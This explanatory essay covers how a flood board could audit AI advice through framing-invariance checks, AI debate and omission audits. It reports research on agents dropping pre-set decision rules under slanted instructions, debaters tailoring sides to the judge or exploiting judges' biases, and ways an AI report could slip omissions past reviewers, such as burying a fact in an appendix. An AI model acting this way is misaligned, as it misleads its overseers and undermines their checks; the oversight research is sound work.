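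Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving out the rule that connected estimates to conclusions. With neutral instructions, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the slanted instructions, only 2 did. The river board should therefore check the recommendation separately from the figures, because an AI can report that 80 of 100 homes stay dry under every wording and still change its conclusion about whether the levees are worth building.

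Alizadeh and colleagues openly told the agents to favor one answer, which goes well beyond rewording. In a milder test, they told the agents to act as a researcher who believed the hypothesis, and neither the average estimates nor the verdicts changed noticeably. Liu's agents reacted much more to a single sentence, possibly because it described evidence while the milder test described only a belief, but the models and tasks also differed.

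Writing the decision rule into the instructions makes models more cautious, so they report fewer false positives but miss more real signals. When Liu told the agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no signal at the 5 percent level, false positives fell from 34 to 3 percent for Opus, from 20 to 0 for Sol and from 41 to 1 for Terra. Among samples with the strongest signal, detection rates fell from 74 to 45 percent for Opus and from 59 to 6 percent for Sol. Liu did not test the rule together with the optimistic and skeptical sentences, so it is unknown whether the rule would also protect against slanted wording.

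A model's sensitivity is at best a rough guide to people's. Dütting and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict how people would react to different marketing messages. People reacted in the predicted direction, but less strongly and with more variation. Different models can also start from very different positions. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) asked several small open models to judge 999 factual claims. One accepted 88 percent of them and another only 25 percent. If a board used just one of these models to test its wording, the results would mostly reflect that model.

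The direction of the effect also depends on the task. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about social stereotypes. In one test, where the correct answer was always that the text did not give enough information, the models showed about twice as much bias when the question was worded negatively. In another test, positive wording produced more harmful answers. A board therefore can't use a single correction for a model's sensitivity to wording on every task.

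Lim and colleagues also developed a way to reduce this sensitivity. The model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, drafts guidelines for treating the two versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This reduced the gap between framings by 92 percent on average in the stereotype test, but it was less effective in the test of harmful answers, where the gap for one Llama model fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. The method suits an advisor, whose answers should not depend on how the board phrases a question. A model trained or instructed to ignore framing would not work as a stand-in reader, though, because it could no longer help the board detect wording that would sway people.

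### Showing both wordings together

Gigerenzer recommends that doctors state both frames instead of choosing one, for example that five years after surgery 90 percent of patients are alive and 10 percent are dead. He cites studies in which framing effects tended to disappear when people received full information. Stating both outcomes also addresses a weakness of the disease problem, where "200 people will be saved" leaves readers to work out what happens to the other 400.

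Two medical examples suggest that presenting both positive and negative wordings is not always neutral. In the experiment reported in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates favored surgery more than those who saw only death rates, as did people who saw only survival rates. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a randomized experiment in which people who read only negative wording found the more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than people who read either positive or mixed wording. Because the combined version worked much like the positive one in both cases, an AI might still steer people toward a risky option while presenting both wordings.

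The order in which people read the two wordings matters too. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021) tested 1,846 people on six types of framing problem. Seeing both wordings at once made people more consistent. But a separate test that varied the order suggested that people formed a view from the first wording and then made their second answer agree with it. When the wording about gains came first, more people chose the certain option both times. Making people decide slowly did not make them more consistent than letting them take their usual time.

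The board could still adopt the combined version as its standard format, with half the readers seeing the dry homes first and half seeing the flooded homes first. If the order changes their choices, the decision fails the check. The format should also cover every option, including leaving the levees as they are. Gigerenzer points out that patients told either "90 percent survive" or "10 percent die" still have to guess how many would survive without the surgery. Tversky and Kahneman describe a more general version of this remedy, in which people convert every description of a problem into one standard form before judging it, so that the original wording can no longer matter. People rarely do this themselves, but a staff member can do it for the board by putting every proposal into the same table.

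### What a stable decision can hide

A decision can survive every rewording and still rest on a biased selection of facts. If the AI's report never mentions that higher levees would flood the next town downstream, every equivalent version will leave that out too, and the whole panel may choose levees whichever version they read. An omission audit is needed to find relevant facts that the report left out.

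The check's results are also ambiguous for emphasis frames, since a reader who changes sides may have learned something relevant. The board can still run the comparison to see how much the emphasis matters, but it should not count a difference as a mistake. It could ask which considerations every reader should see, or hear opponents argue for rival emphases in a debate.

Even equivalence frames require someone to judge whether the versions are equivalent, which is difficult. De Lima and colleagues had one AI model reword 191,817 factual claims in five styles and a second model check that the main assertion had not changed. About 8 percent of the rewordings failed. But in the researchers' own examples, one rewording attributes a musician's birthplace to "a widely recognized authority" and another calls him "legendary". Both keep the basic claim, but the first adds a source and the second adds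 praise. If a river board's versions differed in this way, readers could have good reasons to react differently. A proof checker can confirm that 80 dry homes out of 100 means 20 flooded ones, but it can't rule out further inferences that readers may draw from a phrase like "legendary levees".

The same project offers some reassurance about certified results. Across 2,400 judgments of whether claims were true, framing changed how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. That fits the idea that framing has less effect when the facts are solid. However, participants judged only truth, and the disease problem shows that people can accept the same facts and still make different choices.

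Rewording can also change many readers' choices without changing the totals. Suppose that switching from "dry" to "flooded" moves 20 percent of readers from levees to buyouts and another 20 percent from buyouts to levees. The totals stay the same, so the decision passes the check, although two readers in five would have chosen differently. Testing the two versions on separate groups can't reveal this, because nobody reads both. Asking readers for their reasons may give a hint, for example if one group talks mostly about safety and the other about cost.

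Small effects can add up over a series of decisions. De Lima and colleagues trained small models to be slightly more willing to accept false claims in certain styles, then showed them 100 claims in a row. The altered models did noticeably worse than the unaltered baseline when accepting a claim led to more claims like it, but most of the difference disappeared when the claims came at random. A board that consults an AI over many months, and asks follow-up questions about whatever it found convincing, is closer to the first situation. Its judgment could drift even if it passed an invariance check on each report.

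### Panel time and false alarms

Rewording takes little computation. De Lima and colleagues' figures work out to about three seconds of processing on one graphics card per reworded claim. Lim and colleagues' method makes four model calls per question instead of one, a trivial increase for a decision about levees.

The human panel takes up most of the time this check requires. If 340 people each spend 15 minutes reading a version and choosing, that takes 85 hours in total, not counting the time needed to recruit them and explain how the river behaves. Recruitment could take weeks, so there would be no time for it if an AI supplied its report just before the flood season. The board can prepare by recruiting a panel in advance and agreeing on a standard format, so that only the figures change from one decision to the next.

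Testing more versions requires more readers and raises the chance of a false alarm. Detecting the same 15-point shift between any two of four versions takes 680 readers. Four versions also involve six pairwise comparisons, so if each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 20 percent. A stricter threshold for each comparison would prevent this increase but require still more readers. For most decisions, the board would do better to test two versions that differ as much as possible while remaining equivalent, after using models to find the pair most likely to produce a difference.

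## Having AI systems debate the framing

An invariance check can show that readers choose differently when a report stresses the lost wetland instead of the dry homes, but not which of the two deserves more attention. Debate is meant to help the board decide that by giving each AI an opponent. If one AI bases its case for levees on the 80 homes that stay dry, the other gains by pointing out what that case omits, such as the lost wetland. Independent advisors can't point out omissions in one another's answers because they never see them.

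### How debate is supposed to expose errors

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems take short turns defending different answers to the same question, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025).

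Suppose the levee plan has 1,024 cost items, and one AI claims they total 90 million dollars when the true total is 98 million. A computer could add up the prices but couldn't tell whether each one was right, and the board has no time to check them all. The opposing AI asks the first AI for a total for each half of the list. The two totals must add up to 90 million, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks the first AI to split that half in the same way. After ten splits, a single item is left, such as a pump, and the board can compare its price with the supplier's quote. A list twice as long would take only one more split.

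Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve. A judge limited to fast computations who hears from one AI can verify answers to problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

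### A debate about the levees

To defend against framing influence, the rules need one change. A debater may contest the question, the comparison or the emphasis as well as the answer. For the river authority, the procedure could work like this:

1. The board gives both AIs the same certified results and assigns each an option to defend. It does not tell them what its members think.
2. Each AI writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The statement says which question the board should ask, which comparison answers it, and which facts matter most.
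3. The AIs exchange statements and reply for two more rounds, writing at the same time in each round.
4. A staff member lists the disputes and separates those that evidence could settle from those that depend on the board's values.
5. Each judge records an opinion and the reasons for it before talking to the other judges.
6. The board requests the missing evidence, decides the questions of value itself, and then chooses an option.

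Suppose one AI defends levees and the other defends floodplain restoration. The levee debater opens with two certified results. Levees keep 80 of the 100 homes dry in a five-metre flood, and over thirty years they cost less per protected home than restoration. The restoration debater accepts both results. It argues that the board should compare the plans over a hundred years, because the levees will need rebuilding within that time, and should also consider a six-metre flood, which would overtop the levees.

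The levee debater replies that six-metre floods are rare and that restoration would leave the town exposed for the twenty years it takes to complete. The restoration debater says that ten years would be enough. It adds that higher levees would push water onto the next town downstream, which the levee debater's figures ignore. The staff member's list might then look like this:

| Subject of the dispute | Rival positions | What could settle it |
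|---|---|---|
| Question | Costs over thirty years or over a hundred | The board's choice, once it has seen both sets of costs |
| Comparison | A five-metre flood or a six-metre flood | Flood records for how often each occurs, then the board's choice of how much risk to accept |
| Emphasis | Early protection for the town or harm to the town downstream | A flood model for the size of the harm, then the board's judgment of how much it matters |
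| Fact | Restoration takes twenty years or ten | The history of similar projects |

The board started with two certified results in favor of levees. It now knows of one factual dispute to investigate and three choices it might otherwise have made without noticing.

### What is lost when there is no right answer

The original argument for honesty starts from a fixed question with a right answer. If two AIs give different answers, at least one is wrong. A wrong answer has a flaw that the opponent can point to and the judge can recognize. But thirty years and a hundred years are both legitimate periods for comparing costs, so a dispute between them may contain no flaw to find. The search through the cost items worked because the items had to add up to the total. A dispute over the period can't be narrowed down in this way to a single item that the board could look up.

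Part of the argument still holds. The restoration debater gains by raising any fact that would turn the board against levees, so the levee debater can't easily hide such a fact if its opponent knows it and the board can understand it. But winning no longer suggests that a debater is right, because what persuades the judge may depend more on the debaters than on the options.

In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues had four models debate questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They first asked each model repeatedly which side it favored and dropped every question on which any model changed sides after a rewording, leaving 145 of 300. The debaters were more persuasive to a weaker model acting as judge when they defended the side they already favored. But another model, which compared the arguments in pairs, rated those that went against a debater's own view as better,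 particularly for clarity and relevance.

This link between belief and persuasion could help a debate reach the right answer when there is one and the debaters' beliefs are accurate. In a dispute over frames, it could pass the debaters' own leanings on to the board. If both AIs lean toward levees, the one assigned to defend restoration may argue less persuasively because of that leaning, and the board would mistake this for a weakness in the case for restoration.

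The procedure for the river board also reflects two of the other results. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited a description of the judge over the one they favored themselves, which is a reason to hide the members' opinions. Having the debaters write at the same time removes the significant advantage that the second speaker had when they took turns.

The way a debater presents its case also matters. In a test with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical style shifted judgments by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

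### Rival frames in politics

Political scientists have studied competing frames for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) asked adults and students about two issues, a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Participants read arguments for one side or for both, and the arguments varied in strength and in how often they appeared. The researchers had judged strength beforehand by asking other people how persuasive each argument was.

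Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it. When two strong frames supported opposite sides, their effects tended to cancel out. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, and a weak argument sometimes pushed people toward the other side. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it, so an AI could not make a weak argument persuasive just by repeating it.

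A standard model of attitudes, which Chong and Druckman also use, helps to explain these results. It treats a person's attitude $A$ toward an option as a weighted sum:

$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is how well the person thinks the option does on consideration $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that consideration counts at the moment of judgment. The weights add up to 1, and an emphasis frame works by changing them.

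Suppose a board member rates levees at +8 for protecting the town soon and at −6 for their effect downstream. After a report that stresses the town, she might give these considerations weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so her attitude is 6.4 − 1.2 = 5.2. A report that stresses the harm downstream might reverse the weights, which gives 1.6 − 4.8 = −3.2, and she would oppose the levees. If she read both reports and their frames were equally strong, the weights would be 0.5 each and her attitude would be +1. But if the argument about the town is stronger and the weights settle at 0.7 and 0.3, her attitude is 3.8. Even after hearing both sides, she is closer to the 5.2 she would reach from the town report alone than to the +1 she would reach from equally strong frames.

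A consideration gains weight if people understand it, think of it, and see it as relevant to the decision. Water in the streets easily meets all three conditions. Losing the sediment that a floodplain would have trapped might do more damage over fifty years, but a member who doesn't know what sediment does to a river will give it little weight. Chong and Druckman therefore warn against assuming that a strong frame is a sound one. A frame can be strong because of fear, a familiar symbol or a popular endorsement.

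Timing also changes how well rival frames balance each other. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages canceled out when people received them together. When the messages came at different times, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message held more stable opinions and gave that message more weight. A board that hears about levees in March and restoration in May could be biased toward either one, depending on how closely its members listened in March. The board should therefore hear both cases in one sitting.

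*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior, and the effects were small in studies that included a competing frame. Researchers often express such effects as $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By a common convention, a medium effect is about $d = 0.5$ and a small one about $d = 0.2$. If a frame had no effect, a random person who read it would have a 50 percent chance of favoring the policy more than a random person who did not. With normally distributed attitudes, an effect of 0.5 would raise that chance to about 64 percent, and one of 0.2 to about 56 percent.

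The studies with competing frames probably included both evenly matched and lopsided pairs, so their small average effects do not rule out a large effect when a strong frame faces a weak one. The rival frames in those studies came from researchers or real political disputes, whereas in a debate between AIs, the board depends on the second AI to come up with a good rival frame.

### People as judges of AI debates

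The most direct evidence on AI debate comes from tests of factual claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each defended one of the statements over three turns of at most 100 words. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it.

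| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant, but the small drop under consultancy was not. The votes, including the weighted one, came from regrouping the answers of people who had read debates. More confident judges were right more often. Of the judges who had read debates on the question they answered, 61 percent were correct, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

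The result for single judges is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from roughly 47 to 68 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The judges also started below 50 percent, so 8.7 of the 16.3 points they gained only brought them up to that level. Judges who became confused and started guessing would, on average, have gained those 8.7 points too.

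*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) found a similar advantage for debate. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Both debaters were GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
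|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

The final 10-point difference is statistically significant for the whole sample, but the difference among the skeptical judges could be due to chance. Debate helped largely by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept it only 49 percent of the time.

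Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence after hearing from a single persuasive AI was less accurate than if they had always said 50 percent.

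In both experiments, consultants defended a false answer about half the time. A real advisor may be right more often, in which case consultancy would do better than it did in these experiments. But the comparison fits the river board's situation reasonably well, because the board can't tell whether its advisor shares its goals.

These tests concern factual claims, not the choice of frame. They show that an opposing AI can protect people from a false statement, but they do not show that it can help people choose sensibly between counting costs over thirty years and over a hundred. Accuracy cannot measure success at that task, because neither period is correct.

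Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts could be adapted into a closer test. A coin flip would still determine which method the programming agent favored, but a second AI would argue for the alternative. If the coin flip's 72-point effect shrank, the debate would have made the analysts' choices less dependent on which side their agent took.

### AI models as judges

Replacing human judges with a trusted model would save time, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results when they had weaker models judge the same debates. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate under consultancy, so its decline was not specific to debate.

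Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and requiring copies of one model to reach a consensus made their decisions worse. In these consensus panels, judges in the minority were much more likely than the others to switch sides, and they switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

A model that becomes less accurate about facts after reading a debate is poorly suited to choosing the board's frame. It could still do clerical work, such as listing the points in dispute or noting which objections went unanswered. The board can check that work against the transcript.

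### Whether AI debaters offer different frames

Debate can correct a one-sided emphasis only if the opponent raises a different one. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found that AI models tend to make the same arguments. They gave five leading models the questions from 195 New York Times debates and compared the models' essays with 1,039 essays by the newspaper's human contributors. They found that 65.3 percent of the human essays had a main argument that no other writer in the same debate had made. The figure was 3.4 percent for the models' representative arguments, one from each model.

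One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about advertising, cultural differences, and religious purification rituals.

Telling the models to vary their claims as widely as possible helped only in part. A typical model then recovered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together recovered 73.9 percent. Together they found 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that a single person had made. Roughly 40 to 52 percent of each model's varied arguments had no counterpart in the human essays, though some of those may be worthwhile ideas that the writers missed.

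The gap between 65.3 and 3.4 percent probably overstates how original people are in general, since the newspaper invited its contributors and had good reason to choose people who would disagree. The figures also depend on an AI model's judgment of which arguments overlapped, although it agreed with human annotators on that basic question 93 percent of the time. Formal debate also forces the AIs' arguments to differ somewhat, because each AI has to defend its own side.

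Two AIs arguing opposite sides can still share a frame. For example, they could argue over whether levees or restoration cost less per protected home without debating whether cost per home is the right measure. The models in Kim, Chang and colleagues' study also gave similar reasons for the same main argument. Only 9.1 percent of the models' supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0 percent of people's. Giving the models a person's main argument, background and tone closed only part of the gap. The models tended to repeat general, hedged points, while people used more concrete ones.

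Concrete points may matter most to the river board. A resident might know that the only road to the clinic floods before any home does, or that a farmer already lets one meadow flood every spring. The board should collect considerations from residents and its own engineers before the debate, then require the debaters to address them. It can also have several models propose frames and pick the ones that differ most. This takes little extra work and should produce a wider range of frames than two copies of one developer's model would.

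### Judges' time and false balance

The debates on COVID-19 took about 11 minutes each. If the board put ten disputes before seven judges, that would take nearly 13 hours of their combined time, and the disputes about levees would probably need more background than a single factual claim. Ending each debate after a few short rounds would save time, but it could leave out a consideration that takes longer to explain.

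Carro and colleagues point to theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and others (2026) on "debate query complexity", which analyzes how much a human judge needs to read to oversee a debate. The cost example shows why this can be very little, since the board had to look up only one price out of 1,024. Disputes over frames reduce the judge's work less. To decide how much harm to the downstream town should count, a member has to consider the town, the alternatives and her own priorities, and she can't do that by checking a single line of the transcript. The board can save more time by holding debates only on choices that would change its decision.

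Debate can also make a lopsided question look balanced. If nine considerations favor restoration and one weak one favors levees, both debaters still get the same number of words. Research on political framing is somewhat reassuring because weak frames gained little when people could compare them with strong ones. But a skilled debater can make a minor consideration sound important, and a judge who starts with a sensible view has more to lose from hearing a case against it.

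Letting the AIs choose their own sides would avoid forced disagreement. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this as "open debate". If both AIs chose restoration, the board would learn that neither thought levees were the better option to defend. But the choice could also reflect what the AIs expect the board to like, as the 2025 experiments suggest. The board could keep the assigned sides and ask each debater to rank its own points by importance, with a short explanation. A debater might exaggerate a point's importance, but its opponent could challenge the ranking too.

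### Unequal debaters and juries

A more capable debater can win with the weaker case. Using two copies of the same model equalizes their general ability, but both copies share the same leanings, and one has to argue against them. The board can ask each model beforehand which option it favors, using several wordings, and treat an easy win for that option with suspicion. With two different models, the board can also run the debate twice and swap the sides. If the same model wins both times, its skill probably mattered more than the options. If levees win both times, the board has somewhat better evidence that the case for levees is stronger, unless both models favored levees from the start.

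According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and others (2026) show in theory that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and argue that diverse juries may reduce this risk. For example, a debater can appeal to one engineer's fondness for engineering works more easily than to the different preferences of an engineer, a farmer, a nurse and a resident of the downstream town.

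The human judges' votes fit that argument, since groups were more accurate than individuals. Discussing the debate afterwards in small groups did not improve accuracy, with 63.0 percent of people correct before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. For AI judges, the diversity of a panel mattered more than its size. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of panels that used only one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent.

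For factual disputes, the board could therefore use a varied jury that votes before it talks. A vote is less informative in a dispute over frames. A juror who is 95 percent confident that thirty years is the right period may simply hold strong opinions, so there is no clear reason to give confident votes more weight. The jurors' reasons are more useful than the vote count. If the farmer and the nurse both changed sides because of the road to the clinic, the board knows which consideration to examine and can then decide how much it should count.

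A jury can't make up for an option that no debater defends. If one AI argues for levees and the other for restoration, neither gains by mentioning that buyouts might be better than both. The board can add a debater for each option on its list, which makes the debate longer. An option missing from the list, such as raising the houses, would still have no advocate.

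## Searching for alternatives the AI left out

Debate can't help with an option that has no advocate, such as raising the endangered houses. In an omission audit, someone other than the AI looks for gaps like this by comparing what the river authority's board received with what it could have received, and reports what is missing.

### Why a gap is harder to find than an error

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements because they aren't on the page to be checked. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this precise by imagining a reviewer with a perfect test for whether an item belongs on a list. The reviewer can test every listed item and remove the wrong ones, but has to think of a missing item before testing it. If the list contains levees, restoration and buyouts, all three pass even if a fourth valid option is missing, so the test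 can't show that the list is complete.

Reviewers who only strike out entries make a list more accurate without making it more complete. Chen and colleagues report a production system in which AI models wrote answer keys and other reviewers challenged them. Across 43,227 scored items, missing answers outnumbered wrong ones by about ten to one.

An audit is easier when the auditor has a complete list to check against. If the AI's log holds 40 certified results and its report mentions 12, a staff member can look through the other 28. The board should have the log recorded automatically, since an AI that writes its own log could leave results out of the log too. There is no complete list of possible flood policies, so the auditor has to search an open-ended range of options.

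### Comparing a report with its source

AI models can be poor at noticing what is missing from a document, even when they have the original to compare. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71.2 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in the poems. Those models scored 56.9 percent lower on average for omissions than for insertions.

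Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7 percent on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text, has nothing to attend to at an unmarked gap. The models date from early 2025. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this task but not the board's, because a report may word a fact differently from its source.

Clinical notes pose that harder problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that read the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-written note of it. Each complete note was paired with a copy that contained one planted error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight versions of the judge ranked the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, with ties counted as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50 to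 63 percent, where chance would give 50. Telling the judge to look for omissions, combining eight answers and optimizing the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector.

Changing the task worked better. In the method that Fox and colleagues designed:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
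3. A model answers, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

Asking about each fact separately helps more than giving the judge a list. In one set, an ordinary judge ranked 57.0 percent of the omission pairs correctly. Adding a list of facts to its instructions raised this to 63.4 percent, while asking about each fact separately raised it to 78.6 percent. The last step, the rule about critical facts, also matters because a single missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. With false alarms held at 2.1 percent, the rule caught 20.6 percent of the notes with omissions, compared with 7.6 percent for an averaged score.

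Fox and colleagues also tested a cheaper version in which one model lists and checks the facts in a single long answer. The full results were:

| Method | Notes with an omission caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single long answer | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The cheaper method caught more omissions but still failed to flag almost two thirds of the flawed notes. It also returned only a score, so someone would have to search for the missing fact, whereas the more expensive method identifies it.

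On notes from commercial products, the false alarm rate rose to 22.4 percent for the separate-questions method and 44.2 percent for the single-answer method, because real notes leave out much more than the constructed ones. After the researchers reset the single-answer method's threshold, it caught 32.2 percent of the real notes that had a verified omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2 percent. A board would also need to calibrate a detector on its own reports.

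Both methods usually missed a fact that was absent from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the separate questions caught none and the single answer caught 4. An AI could exploit this weakness by mentioning the town downstream only once, in an appendix to its report. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. For the board, the most important section is the summary that members read before they vote.

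### Deciding which facts to check

A flood study may contain thousands of facts, most of which don't belong in a summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hospital records to predict which sentences clinicians would include when summarizing a patient's stay. Their full dataset covered 5,000 admissions. For a new AI-written summary, the detector selects the $K$ sentences from the record that it ranks as most important, uses a language model to check whether the summary covers each one, and shows the reviewer any that are missing. A larger $K$ can reveal more omissions but takes more computation and gives reviewers more to read.

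The researchers set $K$ at 100 and showed two clinicians the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 when a general language model judged importance. Checking each summary took about 18 to 20 seconds and cost between \$0.03 and \$0.13.

These figures measure how many of the flagged omissions were real, not how many real omissions the detector missed. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read whole records of about 580 sentences each. Lin and colleagues do report that the top 100 contained, on average, 52 percent of the sentences that another AI model had matched to the clinicians' own summaries. A river authority also has far fewer past reports to learn from. If those reports never mentioned towns downstream, a detector trained on them would probably rank warnings about those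 towns low.

An auditor who already suspects that a particular fact is missing can test for it directly. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change that fact in the source and measure how well the unchanged summary still fits. Let $\ell(S \mid X)$ be the average log-probability per token that a language model assigns to summary $S$ after reading source $X$, and let $X'$ be the altered source. The score is

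$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X').$$

Suppose the source says that higher levees would flood 40 homes downstream, and the auditor changes this to 60. A summary that mentions the 40 homes now fits the source worse, so $\Delta$ should be large. If the summary doesn't mention them, $\Delta$ should be small.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary that omits the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one that includes it. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaging over up to three replacements for each fact gave 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, and using a single replacement gave 0.713 to 0.779.

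But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the score. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, accuracy fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from matching words, although the comparison is not exact because four pairs had no usable rewording. The auditor also has to name the fact beforehand, so the method can't reveal a concern that nobody has thought of.

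### Reviewers asked to fill the gaps

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers could restore missing entries as well as remove wrong ones. The reviewers received lists of words that were supposed to share a meaning, based on the dictionary database WordNet. Some lists were complete, some contained two wrong words, and some lacked two correct ones. All the reviewers were older open models from the Qwen2.5 family:

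| Reviewer's size | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored | Unsupported additions per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more words partly because it proposed many more. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of those additions may have been right. To remove this doubt, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 lists based on a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", along with all 15 candidate words. It caught planted omissions 64 percent of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54 percent of the complete lists. The difference of 9 points could be due to chance. For wrong entries, the corresponding difference was 30 points.

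The models in these tests answered without a reasoning step. In a related test where GPT-5.1 had to write such a list itself, reasoning raised its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98. Small models were poor at listing the words that satisfied a rule, but they could write the rule as a short program almost perfectly. When a rule defines the complete set, the board should therefore ask for the rule and have a computer apply it. A program can find every home in the property register whose ground floor lies below the five-metre flood line, but it can't list every sensible flood policy, because no rule defines that set.

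### Estimating how many options nobody has listed

For an open set of options, the board can ask two auditors, perhaps a staff engineer and a trusted model, to list options without seeing the AI's list or each other's. Both start from a broad goal that the board sets in advance, as it does with its questions. For example, "reduce flood damage in the town" leaves room for raising houses, which "hold back a five-metre flood" would exclude. A staff member then merges the auditors' lists and looks for options that the AI didn't mention.

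The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many options both auditors missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture and recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many in a later catch carry the mark. Suppose the auditors list $n_1$ and $n_2$ options and have $m$ in common. If they work independently and every option is equally easy to think of, the first auditor's share of the second list should be about the same as that auditor's share of all $N$ options:

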